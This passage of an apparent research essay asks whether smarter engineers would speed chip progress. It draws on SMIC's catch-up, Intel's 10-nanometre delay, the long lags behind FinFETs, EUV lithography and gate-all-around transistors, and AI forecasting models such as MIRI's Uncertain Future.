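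In October 2017 Liang became co-chief executive of SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer. Less than a year later, the company announced that its 14-nanometre process was ready for customers, and production began in late 2019. In December 2020 Liang wrote a resignation letter, though he ended up staying. In it he wrote that he and more than 2,000 engineers had developed five generations, from 28 to 7 nanometres, in about three years, and that most companies would have needed at least ten years.

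The production dates suggest a smaller achievement, though still an impressive one.

| Process | First production at TSMC | First production at SMIC | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | 2011 | 2015 | about 4 years |
| 16 or 14 nm | 2015 | 2019 | about 4 years |
| 7 nm | 2018 | 2021 | about 3 years |

TSMC took about seven years to go from 28 to 7 nanometres, and SMIC took about six. Most of the difference came from the last step, which took SMIC roughly two years and TSMC three. Liang's five generations include a refined version of the 14-nanometre process and an intermediate one on the way to 7 nanometres. SMIC had also been working on 14 nanometres for years before he arrived, in part with the Belgian research centre imec, Huawei and Qualcomm. Ten months is very little time to create a process from nothing, so he probably rescued or redirected work that others had begun.

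SMIC's first 7-nanometre chips were simple ones for mining bitcoin, and the company didn't disclose its yields. When the analysis firm TechInsights examined one in 2022, it found a close copy of TSMC's process. That points to knowledge from TSMC, whether it came from Liang, from others or from taking chips apart. But SMIC's earlier history suggests that knowing TSMC's secrets wasn't enough for its engineers to match TSMC. In 2009 a California jury found that SMIC had misused TSMC's trade secrets, yet it remained years behind for the next decade.

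Other senior people made the same move with less success. Chiang Shang-yi, who had run research at TSMC when Liang worked there, became chief executive of a new chip company in Wuhan in 2019. It ran out of money the following year without producing a chip. He then joined SMIC as vice-chairman, the appointment that had provoked Liang's letter, and left after less than a year. Liang's career alone is poor evidence of the value of star engineers, because people single him out knowing that he succeeded.

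### Catching up or moving the frontier?

Liang's record and the finding that experienced outsiders slow a fab's learning can both be true, because they concern different kinds of work. Hatch and Dyer studied how companies in general learn from production, while Liang was choosing the direction of an entire research programme. Habits that a technician learned on another company's machines can get in the way, but a research director who has seen which approaches fail can save a company that is catching up years of trying them.

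Only a company that is behind others can make this saving. Irwin and Klenow's figures for memory chips show how much a follower can gain from other companies' experience. Suppose the industry has made 100 million chips of some type, 20 million of them at the leading company. If rivals' chips add 30% as much experience as a company's own, the leader has the equivalent of 44 million chips' experience, and a newcomer that has never made one has the equivalent of 30 million. If costs fall by 20% with each doubling of experience, the newcomer's costs are only about 13% higher than the leader's.

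In practice, newcomers often start further behind than that. Appleyard and colleagues found that fabs with poor initial yields had trouble closing the gap, particularly on the most advanced processes, where know-how takes time to spread through job changes and journals. Hiring the right person can spread it faster. Irwin and Klenow mention engineers changing jobs as a possible reason companies learn from each other's output, but they couldn't test this.

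When an engineer moves, however, the industry as a whole has no more ability than before. Samsung gained ability that TSMC lost, although both companies could then use the same know-how. Samsung's customers got 14-nanometre chips a few months sooner than they could have got the equivalent from TSMC, but Intel had been producing them since 2014. SMIC's 7-nanometre process was new for China, but such processes had existed elsewhere for three years. SMIC also couldn't follow TSMC's route to 5 nanometres. TSMC's first 7-nanometre process used conventional lithography, but its 5-nanometre process used ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, which SMIC couldn't buy because of export controls.

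Companies that are behind can still advance the frontier indirectly by putting pressure on the leader. Samsung's progress, to which Liang had contributed, was one reason TSMC started Night Hawk. Samsung announced mass production of its 10-nanometre chips in October 2016, the same quarter that TSMC began to increase output of its own. TSMC had caught up after coming second in the previous generation, and in 2018 it was ahead with 7-nanometre chips.

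Among these cases, that 7-nanometre process is the best candidate for a real gain at the frontier. Between its 2014 and 2015 annual reports, TSMC moved the date for risk production from 2018 to 2017. The night shifts were presumably still running then or had only recently ended. Lessons from the 10-nanometre process may have carried over, since TSMC was working on both with much the same equipment. But TSMC gave no reason for the change, and it had other motives to hurry, as well as a growing research budget. The original 2018 date might also have been cautious.

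If the programme did gain that year, it did so by having people who were no smarter than before work longer hours for more money. An industry-wide rise in ability would also differ from Liang's moves. It would take nobody away from a rival, and it would have to work at the leading companies, which have no finished process to copy and no more advanced competitor to hire from.

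## Do engineers set the pace, or do money and planning?

Even at the leading companies, more capable engineers might not bring the next generation of chips any sooner. Suppose managers first decide how fast chips should improve, perhaps because customers expect a doubling every two years, and then hire as many engineers as that takes. If every engineer became 10% more effective, the managers could keep the same dates with about 9% fewer engineers and spend less on developing each generation.

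Yudkowsky suspected something like this of Intel. The objection is to the assumption that companies would keep buying as much research once each engineer achieved more. It doesn't affect the returns parameter r, which measures how much progress a given amount of research produces.

A single number, ε, can describe how companies respond. When effective research becomes 1% cheaper, they buy ε% more of it. A 10% gain in effectiveness then gives

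eventual lead = ε × 1.4 years

If companies stick to a fixed pace, ε is zero and there is no lead. If they keep their research budgets fixed, ε is 1 and the lead is the full 1.4 years. ε could be above 1 if companies spend more on research when it gets cheaper. Nobody seems to have measured ε for chips, but at several points in the industry's history, plans, money and engineering would have led to different paces.

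### Roadmaps and belief

The industry did make plans. In 1988 the leading American chip companies, which were losing sales to Japanese rivals, founded SEMATECH, a research consortium, with a government subsidy. A national advisory committee then proposed skipping a generation to reach one-gigabit memory chips by 2000. Chip companies disliked the idea, as Bill Spencer of SEMATECH recalled in a talk printed in the National Research Council's *Measuring and Sustaining the New Economy* (2002). Instead, a group drawn mostly from SEMATECH wrote a roadmap for the industry in 1992 and another in 1994. Trade associations from Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan later joined in.

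The roadmaps gave a date for each coming node, the problems engineers had to solve by then, and some possible solutions. Each node cut the width of the smallest feature on a chip by 30%, which halves the area of a transistor (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). A shared date is valuable because a new lithography machine is useless without masks, chemicals and inspection tools that work at the same size. Each supplier can start work years before it has orders, knowing the others are aiming for the same date. This coordination lets the same engineers achieve more.

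Moore's law also puts pressure on the whole industry. In 1996 Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy" because every company knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep to the law's pace (quoted in Schaller, 1996, *The Origin, Nature, and Implications of "Moore's Law"*). IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* gives a similar account, and Mollick (2006) argues that foreign competition turned the law into an accepted fact in the industry.

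Carver Mead, the Caltech professor who popularized the name "Moore's law", said in an interview for the law's fiftieth anniversary (Courtland, *Q&A*) that it describes people, not physics. In his view, better chips take an enormous creative effort by many smart people, who won't make that effort unless they believe it will succeed.

Mead's own career suggests that engineers' research helps shape expectations about progress, though his explanation is sometimes taken to mean that engineers merely carry them out. In the 1960s Moore asked him whether electrons leaking through thin insulators would limit how small a transistor could get. Mead and a graduate student, Bruce Hoeneisen, worked out that transistors could shrink to about 150 nanometres, roughly a hundredth of the minimum size people had assumed. Intel didn't go below 150 nanometres until 2001. Mead says people started to take seriously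 how far away the limit was only after this research.

A shared target can also waste ability. Friedman and Hanbicki argue that Moore's law draws engineers' attention to transistor density and away from energy use and the wiring between components, which increasingly limit performance. If they are right, brilliant engineers may spend their careers on the wrong problem because the industry has agreed on it. Their case rests mostly on psychology, though, and they don't show that a different target would have produced better computers.

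### Paying for the fab

Rock's law, named after the early Intel investor Arthur Rock, is the observation that the cost of a fab doubles about every four years. By 2015 a leading fab cost about $14 billion. In *The Revolution Yet to Happen*, Bell and Gray (1997) thought the cost was doubling faster, with every three-year generation. Rock's law is rougher than Moore's law, and fab costs may have levelled off for a while in the late 1990s.

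Transistors kept getting cheaper because each fab made so many of them. Memory chips quadrupled in capacity with each of Bell and Gray's generations, so a fab that cost twice as much as the last one still cost half as much per bit, provided its owner sold as many chips. The owner therefore wants to run each process long enough to sell that many chips before paying for the next one.

Suppose a company spends $25 billion on each generation, $20 billion of it on the fab and $5 billion on research, and its sales can support a new generation every three years. Engineers who are 10% more effective cut the research bill by about half a billion dollars. If money is the only constraint, the company can afford each generation about three weeks sooner. If engineering work is the only constraint, the same gain makes each generation arrive about three months sooner.

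These invented figures overstate the difference in one respect. Most of a fab's cost is machinery, and much of the machinery's cost is the work of engineers at companies like ASML. More capable engineers there might build machines that process more wafers an hour, which would make a fab cheaper for the same output. Better yields also help the owner recover the investment faster.

In *A Model of Technological Progress in the Microprocessor Industry*, Pillai works out when a company like Intel should buy new equipment. Equipment makers produce innovations at irregular intervals, each of which shrinks transistors by the same percentage. Adopting one is expensive because engineers have to perfect a new production process, so a company does best to let several innovations accumulate and then adopt them all at once. Intel put the cost of its 32-nanometre generation at $7 billion. Pillai estimates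 that Intel adopted every fourth innovation. Equipment makers sold machines for in-between sizes that Intel never used, though other chip companies bought some of them.

If each innovation shrinks transistors by 8.5%, four of them give the usual 30% shrink per node. If fabs become more expensive and Intel waits for a fifth, the next node comes later but shrinks transistors by 36%, so the average rate of progress is the same. In this model, equipment engineers set the pace, while money determines how many innovations go into each node.

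This doesn't answer the objection, because it is an assumption of the model. Pillai treats the rate of innovation at equipment makers as given, but these companies pay for research by selling machines. If chipmakers bought new machines less often, equipment makers might have less to spend on developing the next ones.

### The faster nodes of the 1990s

From the 1960s to the early 1990s, a new node came about every three years. (Transistor counts doubled faster than that because chips also got larger and designs cleverer.) The smallest features measured 500 nanometres in 1992 and 350 in 1995. The roadmap scheduled 250 nanometres for 1998, but it arrived in 1997, and 180 followed in 1999, two years ahead of the old three-year schedule. Records all show the interval falling to about two years, but they date the change anywhere from 1993 to 1998.

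The roadmaps didn't set this pace, since they repeatedly forecast three years while the industry took two. A published schedule may even have encouraged companies to beat it, because they could see from it roughly when their rivals would be ready.

Spencer's account is better evidence for the objection. He said the reason for moving to two years wasn't obvious, except that a group of companies had discussed it and "decided it was possible and therefore desirable". Equipment suppliers then had to produce a new generation every two years. The companies chose this pace, but they couldn't have done so if their suppliers' engineers hadn't been able to meet it. The faster pace also shows that companies will take quicker progress when they can get it, which suggests ε is above zero.

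Jorgenson (2001), in *Information Technology and the U.S. Economy*, attributed the change to growing competition in the chip market, but wrote that no existing model explained it and that it might not last. Competition certainly affected prices. Quality-adjusted chip prices fell by about 22% a year from 1975 to 1994 and about twice as fast from 1994 to 2001, partly because profit margins shrank. But the interval between nodes stayed at two years when prices started to fall more slowly after 2001, so prices are a poor guide to the pace of engineering.

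It is harder to tell whether competition also made engineers work faster. AMD, Intel's main rival in processors, caught up during the 1990s, which fits Jorgenson's explanation. But Pillai cites a study by Goettler and Gordon, which found that competition from AMD had, if anything, made Intel innovate less. Their study covers only those two companies, but the nodes also depended on memory makers and equipment suppliers.

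Money doesn't explain the timing well. Memory prices collapsed in 1995 and 1996, and the industry's total sales fell by about 10%, just as new nodes began to arrive faster. The end of the internet boom in 2000 was a larger shock. If the boom had paid for the faster pace, the pace should have slowed afterwards, but Intel's nodes still came an average of 2.1 years apart from 2001 to 2008. Companies may have protected their research budgets during the slump for fear of falling behind, so a longer shortage of money could still have slowed them.

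Pillai's figures for Intel's processors show how much their performance depended on the equipment and how much on Intel's own designs. Performance means how fast a processor runs a standard set of programs.

| Period | Average time between Intel's nodes | Growth in performance, per year | Performance gain from twice as many transistors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971–1989 | 4.35 years | 28% | 44% |
| 1990–2000 | about 2 years | 50% | 72% |
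| 2001–2008 | 2.1 years | 23% | 10% |

The last column, calculated from Pillai's estimates, holds transistor size constant. Most of the acceleration in the 1990s came from faster innovation at equipment makers, though Pillai has data on only 13 intervals. The change also looks larger at Intel than it was for the industry, because before 1990 memory makers generally got new equipment first.

Pillai leaves open why the equipment makers sped up, but mentions a suggestion that SEMATECH's coordination was responsible. In Jones's equation with λ = 1, shortening the interval from three years to two requires a 50% increase in effective research. The usual growth in effort would take about six years to produce that increase, and engineers are unlikely to have suddenly become 50% more capable. If better coordination accounted for even half of the increase, it had a larger effect than the 10% gain in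 ability considered here would have.

The slowdown after 2000 is more of a problem for the objection. Smaller transistors kept arriving on schedule, but Intel's designers could no longer turn them into much faster processors. Intel had planned to keep extending its Pentium 4 design for years, but the chips got too hot to work properly. It switched to putting several processors, or cores, on each chip, but many programs couldn't use the extra cores well. Intel had the money, the plan and the transistors, and still couldn't keep up its old rate of improvement. Better designers might have found a better way to use the extra transistors, although the heat was a physical problem that talent couldn't have removed entirely.

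### Intel's wait for 10 nanometres

Intel's process engineers ran into trouble a decade later. The company started selling 14-nanometre chips in 2014 and planned to follow them with 10-nanometre ones in 2016. It postponed them to 2017, shipped a few in 2018, and reached high volume only in 2019.

Intel had plenty of money and buyers. It spent more than $12 billion a year on R&D in this period, several times as much as TSMC, although Intel's budget also covered chip design. Demand for its 14-nanometre chips exceeded what its fabs could make in 2018. Weak competition might explain a slow start, because AMD was far behind in 2015. But Intel still couldn't get its new process to work at scale after AMD returned with much better processors in 2017 and TSMC began 7-nanometre production in 2018.

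The problem was yield. Intel tried to fit 2.7 times as many transistors into the same area, instead of the usual doubling, without ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines. Engineers had to print some layers in many passes, each of which could add defects. Bob Swan, who later became chief executive, admitted that Intel had set more aggressive targets just as the work was getting harder.

So the delay was partly a failure of planning, but the plan failed because the managers misjudged the engineering. If a company could hire whatever talent its schedule required, Intel would have done so. It seems to have needed someone who could see in about 2013 that a smaller step would work and a larger one wouldn't, and who had enough authority to insist on it. Choosing a good problem was one of the eight abilities on Shockley's list. TSMC took two smaller steps, to 10 and then 7 nanometres, and reached about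 the same density as Intel's 10-nanometre process.

Intel's failure also delayed the industry's most advanced chips. If its process had worked in 2016, chips of that density would have reached buyers about two years before TSMC's did. That is more than the eventual lead from a 10% gain across the whole industry, though Intel would probably have lost some of it by reaching the next set of problems sooner. However, better judgement isn't the same as higher average ability, since a company with excellent engineers can still set the wrong target.

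### Full order books and slower nodes

Money is now more plentiful than in the 1990s because demand for AI chips is growing fast. Yet TSMC will take three years to move from its N2 process to A14, which will be only about 20% denser.

This could mean that the engineering has become much harder, or that TSMC has little reason to hurry. TSMC has no close rival at the leading edge, and as long as customers will buy everything its fabs can make, building another fab for an existing process may be a better investment than starting on the next process sooner.

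The size of the jump helps to distinguish financial delay from engineering difficulty. In Pillai's model, a company that waits to recover its costs makes a larger jump when it finally moves. TSMC is taking longer and making a smaller jump, which looks more like engineering difficulty. But density doesn't capture all of its engineers' work. AI customers care a great deal about power, and A16, which comes between N2 and A14, moves the power wiring to the back of the chip.

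Demand has had a clearer effect on chip design. In 2024 Nvidia announced that it would release a new generation of AI chips every year instead of every two years. It can do this by having several teams work on successive generations at once, which takes more engineers but not necessarily better ones. More frequent releases don't necessarily speed up progress, since each can be a smaller improvement.

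A16 is the clearest current case of the market delaying a finished process, since the process will be ready about a year before customers' products are. Better process engineers at TSMC could have finished A16 earlier, but it would not have reached buyers any sooner, while better designers at those customers might have saved a year.

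## How long does a better idea take to reach a chip?

Customers' products will arrive about a year after the A16 process is finished, but most of the delay came earlier. A16 uses gate-all-around transistors, which researchers first built in silicon around 1990.

Estimates of the usual lag run from 10 to 20 years. *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Value Chain* (2021), by the consulting firm BCG and the American chip industry's trade association, SIA, gives an average of 10 to 15 years from a research paper to large-scale production. James Clarke of Intel has said that a transistor technology takes 10 to 12 years to develop, according to the Manifold prediction market page *Before 2043, will a leading-edge process node feature a new transistor design*. Sri Samavedam of imec, quoted in Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), puts the time from demonstrating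 a concept to manufacturing it at about 20 years. The estimates probably differ in part because they have different starting points, and a first demonstration can come long before anyone tries to turn it into a product.

Companies work on several generations of chip technology at once, so progress can be fast even if each idea takes a long time to reach a chip. During 2025, TSMC started volume production of N2, continued to develop A16 and A14, and explored what might come after A14. But the lag still delays the benefit of smarter engineers. A brilliant transistor researcher hired today may not affect any chip on sale for a decade or more, while a brilliant yield engineer may affect one within months.

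### From design to volume production

BCG and SIA estimate that hundreds of engineers need several years to design a complex chip, such as a smartphone's main processor. But the AI company OpenAI needed only about nine months to design a recent complex chip.

The fab then takes the wafers through 400 to 1,400 steps, which takes about 12 weeks on average and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes. If the designers find mistakes in the first chips and need two more versions, the three full passes through an advanced fab take 42 to 60 weeks, even if the designers correct each mistake instantly. Wafers spend some of this time waiting for machines, so a fab can speed up an urgent wafer by moving it ahead in the queue, which delays the others.

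Developing a node takes many such passes. Engineers first establish a baseline, a complete sequence of steps that produces working transistors, then raise the yield and test whether the chips will last. TSMC's engineers were still doing all of this for N2 in 2025, the year it went into production. DIGITIMES's *Technology roadmap of logic IC manufacturing* reports that customers used to adopt a new node every 2 years but now take 2.5 to 3, because the processes have become harder and chips more expensive to develop.

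Fabs don't take especially long to build. *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021) covers about 635 fabs built between 1990 and 2020. The average time from the start of construction to production was 682 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. chip fab construction is among the slowest in the world*, with 584 days in Japan, 654 in Taiwan and 736 in the United States. The engineering company Exyte reports a wider gap between Taiwan, at 19 months, and the United States, at 38. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* attributes the difference to permits and to American builders not working around the clock.

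Experience can shorten construction. TSMC took nearly five years to get its first Arizona fab from groundbreaking to production, partly because of labour problems, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to reportedly speed up fab building in the US*. TrendForce, a market research firm, reports that TSMC now needs 1.5 to 2 years to build a fab there because the company and its suppliers have learned the local rules.

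A new fab or process then has to reach high volume. Samsung (2022) announced the start of 3-nanometre production in June 2022, but yields were poor, and SemiAnalysis' *The Future of the Transistor* predicted that the process wouldn't produce chips in high volume until 2024. Even copying a working process to another fab can take years. TSMC has made 3-nanometre chips in volume in Taiwan since 2022, but planned to start trial production in Arizona in 2026 and reach high volume there only by 2028.

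| Stage | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Designing a complex chip | several years | BCG and SIA |
| One pass through an advanced fab | 14–20 weeks | BCG and SIA |
| Developing a transistor technology | 10–12 years | Clarke, quoted by Manifold |
| Building a fab | 1.9 years on average | VerWey |
| From first production to high volume | about 2 years for Samsung's 3 nm | SemiAnalysis |

Adding these times together would overstate the total because the stages overlap. A company can build a fab while it is still developing the process, and its customers can start designing chips before either is ready.

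### The FinFET

In a flat transistor, the gate that switches the current on and off sits above the channel the current flows through. When the channel gets very short, current leaks underneath even when the transistor is off. The FinFET stands the channel on its edge so the gate can control it from both sides and the top. Digh Hisamoto and colleagues at Hitachi built the first one in 1989.

The version the industry took up came from the University of California, Berkeley. In 1996 DARPA, the US military's research agency, asked for ideas for transistors smaller than 25 nanometres, when the industry was making 250-nanometre ones. Chenming Hu, Liang Mong-song's doctoral supervisor, had already been thinking about the problem with his students, and he and two colleagues agreed on what to propose in about five minutes. He wrote the proposal by hand on a ten-hour flight, as he recalls in IEEE Spectrum's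 *The Origins of Intel's New Transistor, and Its Future* (2011). The team won the contract in 1997 and published a working device in 1999. When people asked Hu how long it would take to reach production, he said about ten years. Intel announced in May 2011 that it would start high-volume production by the end of that year.

Hu's forecast was good because he knew how much work remained. The fins had to be thinner than printing machines could draw directly, so engineers learned to coat the sides of a larger pattern and use the coating as a stencil. They also had to make billions of fins with the same height and width. Circuit designers had to adapt too. Hu thought this was probably the bigger obstacle, and that Intel had an advantage because its designers and process engineers worked in the same company. Intel's Mark Bohr said that the Berkeley work, earlier publications and Intel's own research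 in the 2000s gradually built confidence in the new structure (Rhodes, 2011, *Radical new Intel transistor based on UC Berkeley's FinFET*).

The industry could wait to adopt FinFETs because flat transistors kept improving. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Full-scale use of FinFETs has started* credits strained silicon, whose stretched or squeezed crystal lets current flow more easily, and metal gates with better insulation. These carried flat transistors down to the 32-nanometre node. TSMC still used flat transistors at its next node and switched to FinFETs only at 16 nanometres.

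But during the wait, chips used more power than they should have, because leakage kept voltages from falling as transistors shrank. At the 90-nanometre node, Hu says, chips ran at 1.2 volts instead of the 0.9 expected from the trend. Power rises with the square of voltage, so they used nearly 80% more than they would have at 0.9 volts. By 45 nanometres the voltage was twice the trend value, so chips used four times the power. A FinFET ready for production five years earlier would probably have found buyers, although it might not have removed all of this excess.

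### Extreme ultraviolet lithography

Light with a shorter wavelength can print finer lines. When Hiroo Kinoshita, a researcher at the Japanese telephone company NTT, started work on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography in the mid-1980s, chip factories still used mercury lamps with wavelengths of around 400 nanometres. The industry eventually chose a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres for EUV. Kinoshita presented the first EUV images in 1986, to an audience that didn't believe the method had a future.

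The basic physics worked early. In 1990, researchers at AT&T printed 50-nanometre patterns with EUV light (Naulleau, 2019, *EUV Lithography*). The smallest features on commercial chips were then about ten times as wide. But the researchers got their light from a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator, and nobody sold a light source, mirrors or light-sensitive coatings suitable for a factory.

Almost everything absorbs EUV light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. Even the best mirrors reflect only about 70% of the light. After twelve mirrors, 1.4% is left (0.7¹²), so the source has to be extremely bright. SPIE's *Hiroo Kinoshita* describes how an Intel-led American research consortium began with six candidate light sources and compared them every six months. The eventual winner, a plasma made by firing a laser at tin, came last in the first comparison.

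Even with tin, the output of these sources stayed at a few watts for years. In 2013 Cymer, a Californian supplier, reported passing 10 watts by hitting the tin with one laser pulse before the main one. ASML bought Cymer that year and eventually reached 250 watts, enough to print 125 wafers an hour. If speed is proportional to power, a 10-watt machine would print five an hour.

ASML shipped its first prototype EUV machines in 2006 and a pre-production machine in 2010, but the first product made with EUV, a Samsung phone, didn't go on sale until 2019. Jos Benschop, who started ASML's EUV programme in 1997, once expected volume production in 2006. In *Making EUV* (Hofman, 2022), he says that even after the launch, chipmakers needed one or two nodes to learn to use the technology. They also had to improve the masks, coatings and design software. If a node takes two years, this learning explains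 two to four of the nine years between 2010 and 2019, and the weak light source probably explains most of the rest.

Meanwhile, TSMC got as far as its first 7-nanometre chips by printing fine layers in several passes on the older machines. EDACafe (2019) reports that avoiding the cost of the extra passes was a major attraction of EUV. Having an alternative may also have affected how many people worked on EUV. ASML gave its prototype to a small team with modest resources in 2001, and its largest customers didn't start paying for the research until 2012.

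The next version of EUV, whose optics can print finer lines, is taking less time. *The next 20 years of IC evolution* quotes Luc Van den hove, then imec's chief executive, as saying that the original took about ten years to go from the first machine to volume production, and that the new version would have only three. Yen's *EUV lithography* dates the new machines to 2024. Intel now plans to use them from 2027 or 2028, which would be three or four years later, although ASML had hoped for 2025. Engineers could reuse much of what they had learned about tin, vacuum and masks.

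### The gate-all-around transistor

A gate-all-around transistor extends the FinFET design by surrounding the channel with the gate on all four sides. *The Last Silicon Transistor* (Ye, Ernst and Khare, 2019) dates the first silicon version to 1990, though Wikipedia's *List of semiconductor scale examples* includes one that Toshiba demonstrated in 1988.

For years researchers worked on the wrong shape for the transistor's channel. By 2003 they had narrowed it to a nanowire, which leaked very little current when off but carried too little when on. Samsung engineers stacked several wires in 2004, but tall stacks got in the way of the wiring above, each extra wire slowed the switching, and the wires tended to have rough edges. In 2006 Thomas Ernst's group at the French laboratory CEA-Leti replaced the wires with thin, flat sheets, which can carry more current and still give the gate good control.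 IBM showed in 2017 that a stack of sheets had a wider channel than a FinFET of the same area.

Manufacturing methods also had to improve. To make the flat sheets, engineers grow alternating layers of silicon and silicon-germanium, etch the silicon-germanium away, and fill the gaps with insulator and metal. Filling the gaps relies on atomic layer deposition, which adds material one layer of atoms at a time and entered chip production only in the late 2000s. A team that thought of the sheets in 1990 would therefore have struggled to mass-produce them.

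By the time the method was available, the FinFET was too, and it remained good enough for another decade. Samsung stopped using FinFETs at 3 nanometres, but TSMC used them for one more generation. Both companies started 3-nanometre production in 2022, but only Samsung had serious yield problems. TSMC began volume production of its first gate-all-around chips in the last quarter of 2025, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC officially begins 2nm chip volume production in Q4 2025* (2025).

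| Invention | First demonstration | Practical version | Volume production | Lag from first demonstration | Lag from practical version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinFET | 1989 | 1999, Berkeley | 2011, Intel | 22 years | 12 years |
| EUV lithography | 1986 | 2006, ASML's prototypes | 2019 | 33 years | 13 years |
| Gate-all-around transistor | 1990 | 2006, CEA-Leti's sheets | 2025, TSMC | 35 years | 19 years |

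Which version counts as practical is a matter of judgement, but the figures in the last column are close to the industry's estimates of 10 to 20 years. The earlier period, when people knew the principle but had no practical way to use it, varied much more.

All three inventions required new structures or machines, so they took longer than most improvements do. An engineer who finds a better way to etch one layer needs a few test wafers and the fab manager's approval. The industry's progress also depends on thousands of these smaller ideas, and there is no comparable record of how long they take.

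### Which delays would better thinking shorten?

Better judgement would have helped most where researchers pursued the wrong approach. Moving from nanowires to flat sheets took about three years and needed no new discovery in physics. Someone might also have thought of hitting the tin twice several years before 2013. Both steps look easier in hindsight than they were, but one person's insight can replace a long series of experiments in steps like these.

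Simulation can replace experiments too. An accurate model of how a fin leaks current lets engineers reject a bad shape without making it. When they need wafers, they can save time by testing several options in the same batch. Testing ten recipes one after another takes 2.7 years at 14 weeks each, while testing all ten in one batch takes 14 weeks. But engineers can do this only if they know in advance which ten to try. If each experiment depends on the result of the last one, they can save time only by finding a way to need fewer experiments.

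Smarter engineers can't make a wafer already in the fab finish its 1,400 steps sooner. Reliability tests are also hard to shorten. Engineers speed up ageing with heat and high voltage, but a common test still runs for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, because it measures how the chip changes over time. Construction has to wait for concrete to set and inspectors to visit. Smarter engineers at equipment makers could eventually build faster machines, but those machines would also take a long time to develop.

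The years when an older method was good enough are harder to classify. Clever engineers caused part of this delay by developing strained silicon and repeated printing, which made the FinFET and EUV less urgent. The 33 years that EUV took were therefore not all lost progress. If all engineers became more capable, they would improve the old methods as well as the new ones. Chips would get better faster, but the replacements might arrive no earlier.

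### Do engineers wait for their computers?

Simulations run only as fast as existing computers allow, however clever the engineer is. The commenter who disputed Yudkowsky's guess about 1998 computers had this in mind, and some people in later discussions argued that this limit sets the pace of Moore's law. If designing and checking next year's chip takes a year of computing on this year's machines, the result is a steady doubling, and smarter engineers would make little difference.

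A critic replied that this doesn't fit the history. If the simulations had to run step by step on one fast processor, chip progress should have stalled in the 2000s, when processors stopped getting much faster at individual steps, but density kept growing. If the work could be split among many processors, Intel could have got ahead of Moore's law by buying more computers, and the critic doubted that Intel spent enough on them for computing power to be the main limit.

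The other side answered that computing can be a partial limit. Suppose engineers spend 30% of their time waiting for simulations. Faster computers could save at most that 30%, so at some point another machine costs more than the time is worth. A company can also wait a year or two and buy much faster machines. Nvidia pays for large, specialized emulators, which imitate a chip before it exists, so it evidently considers some of this waiting worth avoiding.

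The critic seems right that simulation alone doesn't limit the speed of progress. Even if each year of progress needed a full month of computing that nobody could shorten, the computing would still allow engineers who thought instantly to progress up to 12 times as fast. Computing time is also easier to reduce than fab time, because a company can buy more computing power and a good engineer can write a faster program or realize that a simpler model will do.

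### Faster thinking or fewer experiments

Suppose thinking takes up a share p of a project's time, engineers start thinking s times as fast, and everything else takes as long as before. The project then runs faster by a factor of

speedup = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p ÷ s)

If thinking takes 60% of a project's time and engineers do it twice as fast, the project runs 1.43 times as fast. With instant thinking, it runs 2.5 times as fast, because the other 40% of the work remains. The 60% is only an illustration, and no good measurement of the real share seems to exist. The result depends heavily on that share, since instant thinking would make the project 1.43 times as fast if the share were 30% and 10 times as fast if it were 90%.

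Engineers with better judgement can beat this limit by running fewer experiments. In a ten-year project with 16 rounds of experiments, engineers might think for 4.5 months in each round and then wait three months for wafers, which again makes thinking 60% of the total time.

| Change | Length of project | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 years | 1 |
| Thinking 10% faster | 9.5 years | 1.06 |
| Thinking twice as fast | 7 years | 1.43 |
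| Instant thinking | 4 years | 2.5 |
| Half as many rounds | 5 years | 2 |
| Half as many rounds, thinking twice as fast | 3.5 years | 2.9 |

A modest gain in ability saves about five months more if it makes experiments more productive than if it makes thinking faster. Engineers who think 10% faster finish about 6.5 months early, while those who make 10% more progress with each experiment finish about 11 months early.

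AI forecasters disagree about how large such savings could be. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argue that early human-level AI researchers trying to replace the silicon transistor would face the same difficulties as humans. In their example, a company that unveiled a working DNA-based chip in 2027 would still need years to expand production, adapt software and persuade Apple to rely on the chip, and Apple would already have designed its next phones around other chips. Cleverness can't remove most of these delays. But their example is a replacement for silicon, a much bigger change than a better silicon chip.

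Tom Davidson, who studies how quickly AI might advance, is more optimistic in a 2023 draft that Manifold quotes. He thinks billions of AI researchers who thought 1,000 times as fast as humans and optimized every experiment could make hardware progress at least 20 times as fast, and plausibly 100 times. In the ten-year project above, a 20-fold speedup would require instant thinking and only two rounds of experiments. A 100-fold speedup would leave about five weeks for the whole project, less than half the time an average wafer now spends in the fab. Running more projects at once could speed up progress without shortening any of them, but finishing a project like this one in five weeks would also require a much faster fab.

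## If people became more intelligent, when would chips show it?

Engineers with better judgement can save a chip company years of experiments. But if those engineers have to come from raising human intelligence, most methods would take at least 25 years to produce the first of them, which is longer than it usually takes to turn an idea into a chip.

### The Uncertain Future

Around 2009 the Singularity Institute, since renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), built a forecasting website called The Uncertain Future. MIRI's *Visualizing "The Future According to You"* describes its aim as helping people form a mathematically consistent view of when human-level AI would arrive. Users entered their own probabilities, and the site combined them into a curve. The ninth question dealt with human intelligence enhancement and had five parts, which The Uncertain Future lists:

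- when reading a whole human genome would cost less than $1,000
- when laboratories could make human eggs and sperm
- how much more productive children from selected embryos would be as scientists
- how many such future scientists parents would conceive each year
- how much all other methods, such as drugs and implants, would speed up research

Most of these concern embryo selection, in which parents using in vitro fertilization (IVF) choose among their embryos based on the embryos' DNA. *Question 9* focuses on this method because it relies on existing technology and well-understood biology.

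The calculation, set out in *A9 Math*, amounts to

speed of research = M × (100,000 + N × E) ÷ 100,000

Here 100,000 is the number of ordinary researchers, N is the number of selected researchers, E is the number of ordinary researchers each selected one is worth, and M is the effect of the other methods on everybody. Selected children count as researchers from the age of 20, and none retires before the model ends in 2070. Suppose parents conceive 1,000 future scientists a year from 2030, each worth two ordinary ones, and M stays at 1. From 2050, the speed of research then rises each year by 2% of its original level. By 2070 research runs 1.4 times as fast as before and has gained four years of progress, so AI that would have arrived in 2074 arrives in 2070.

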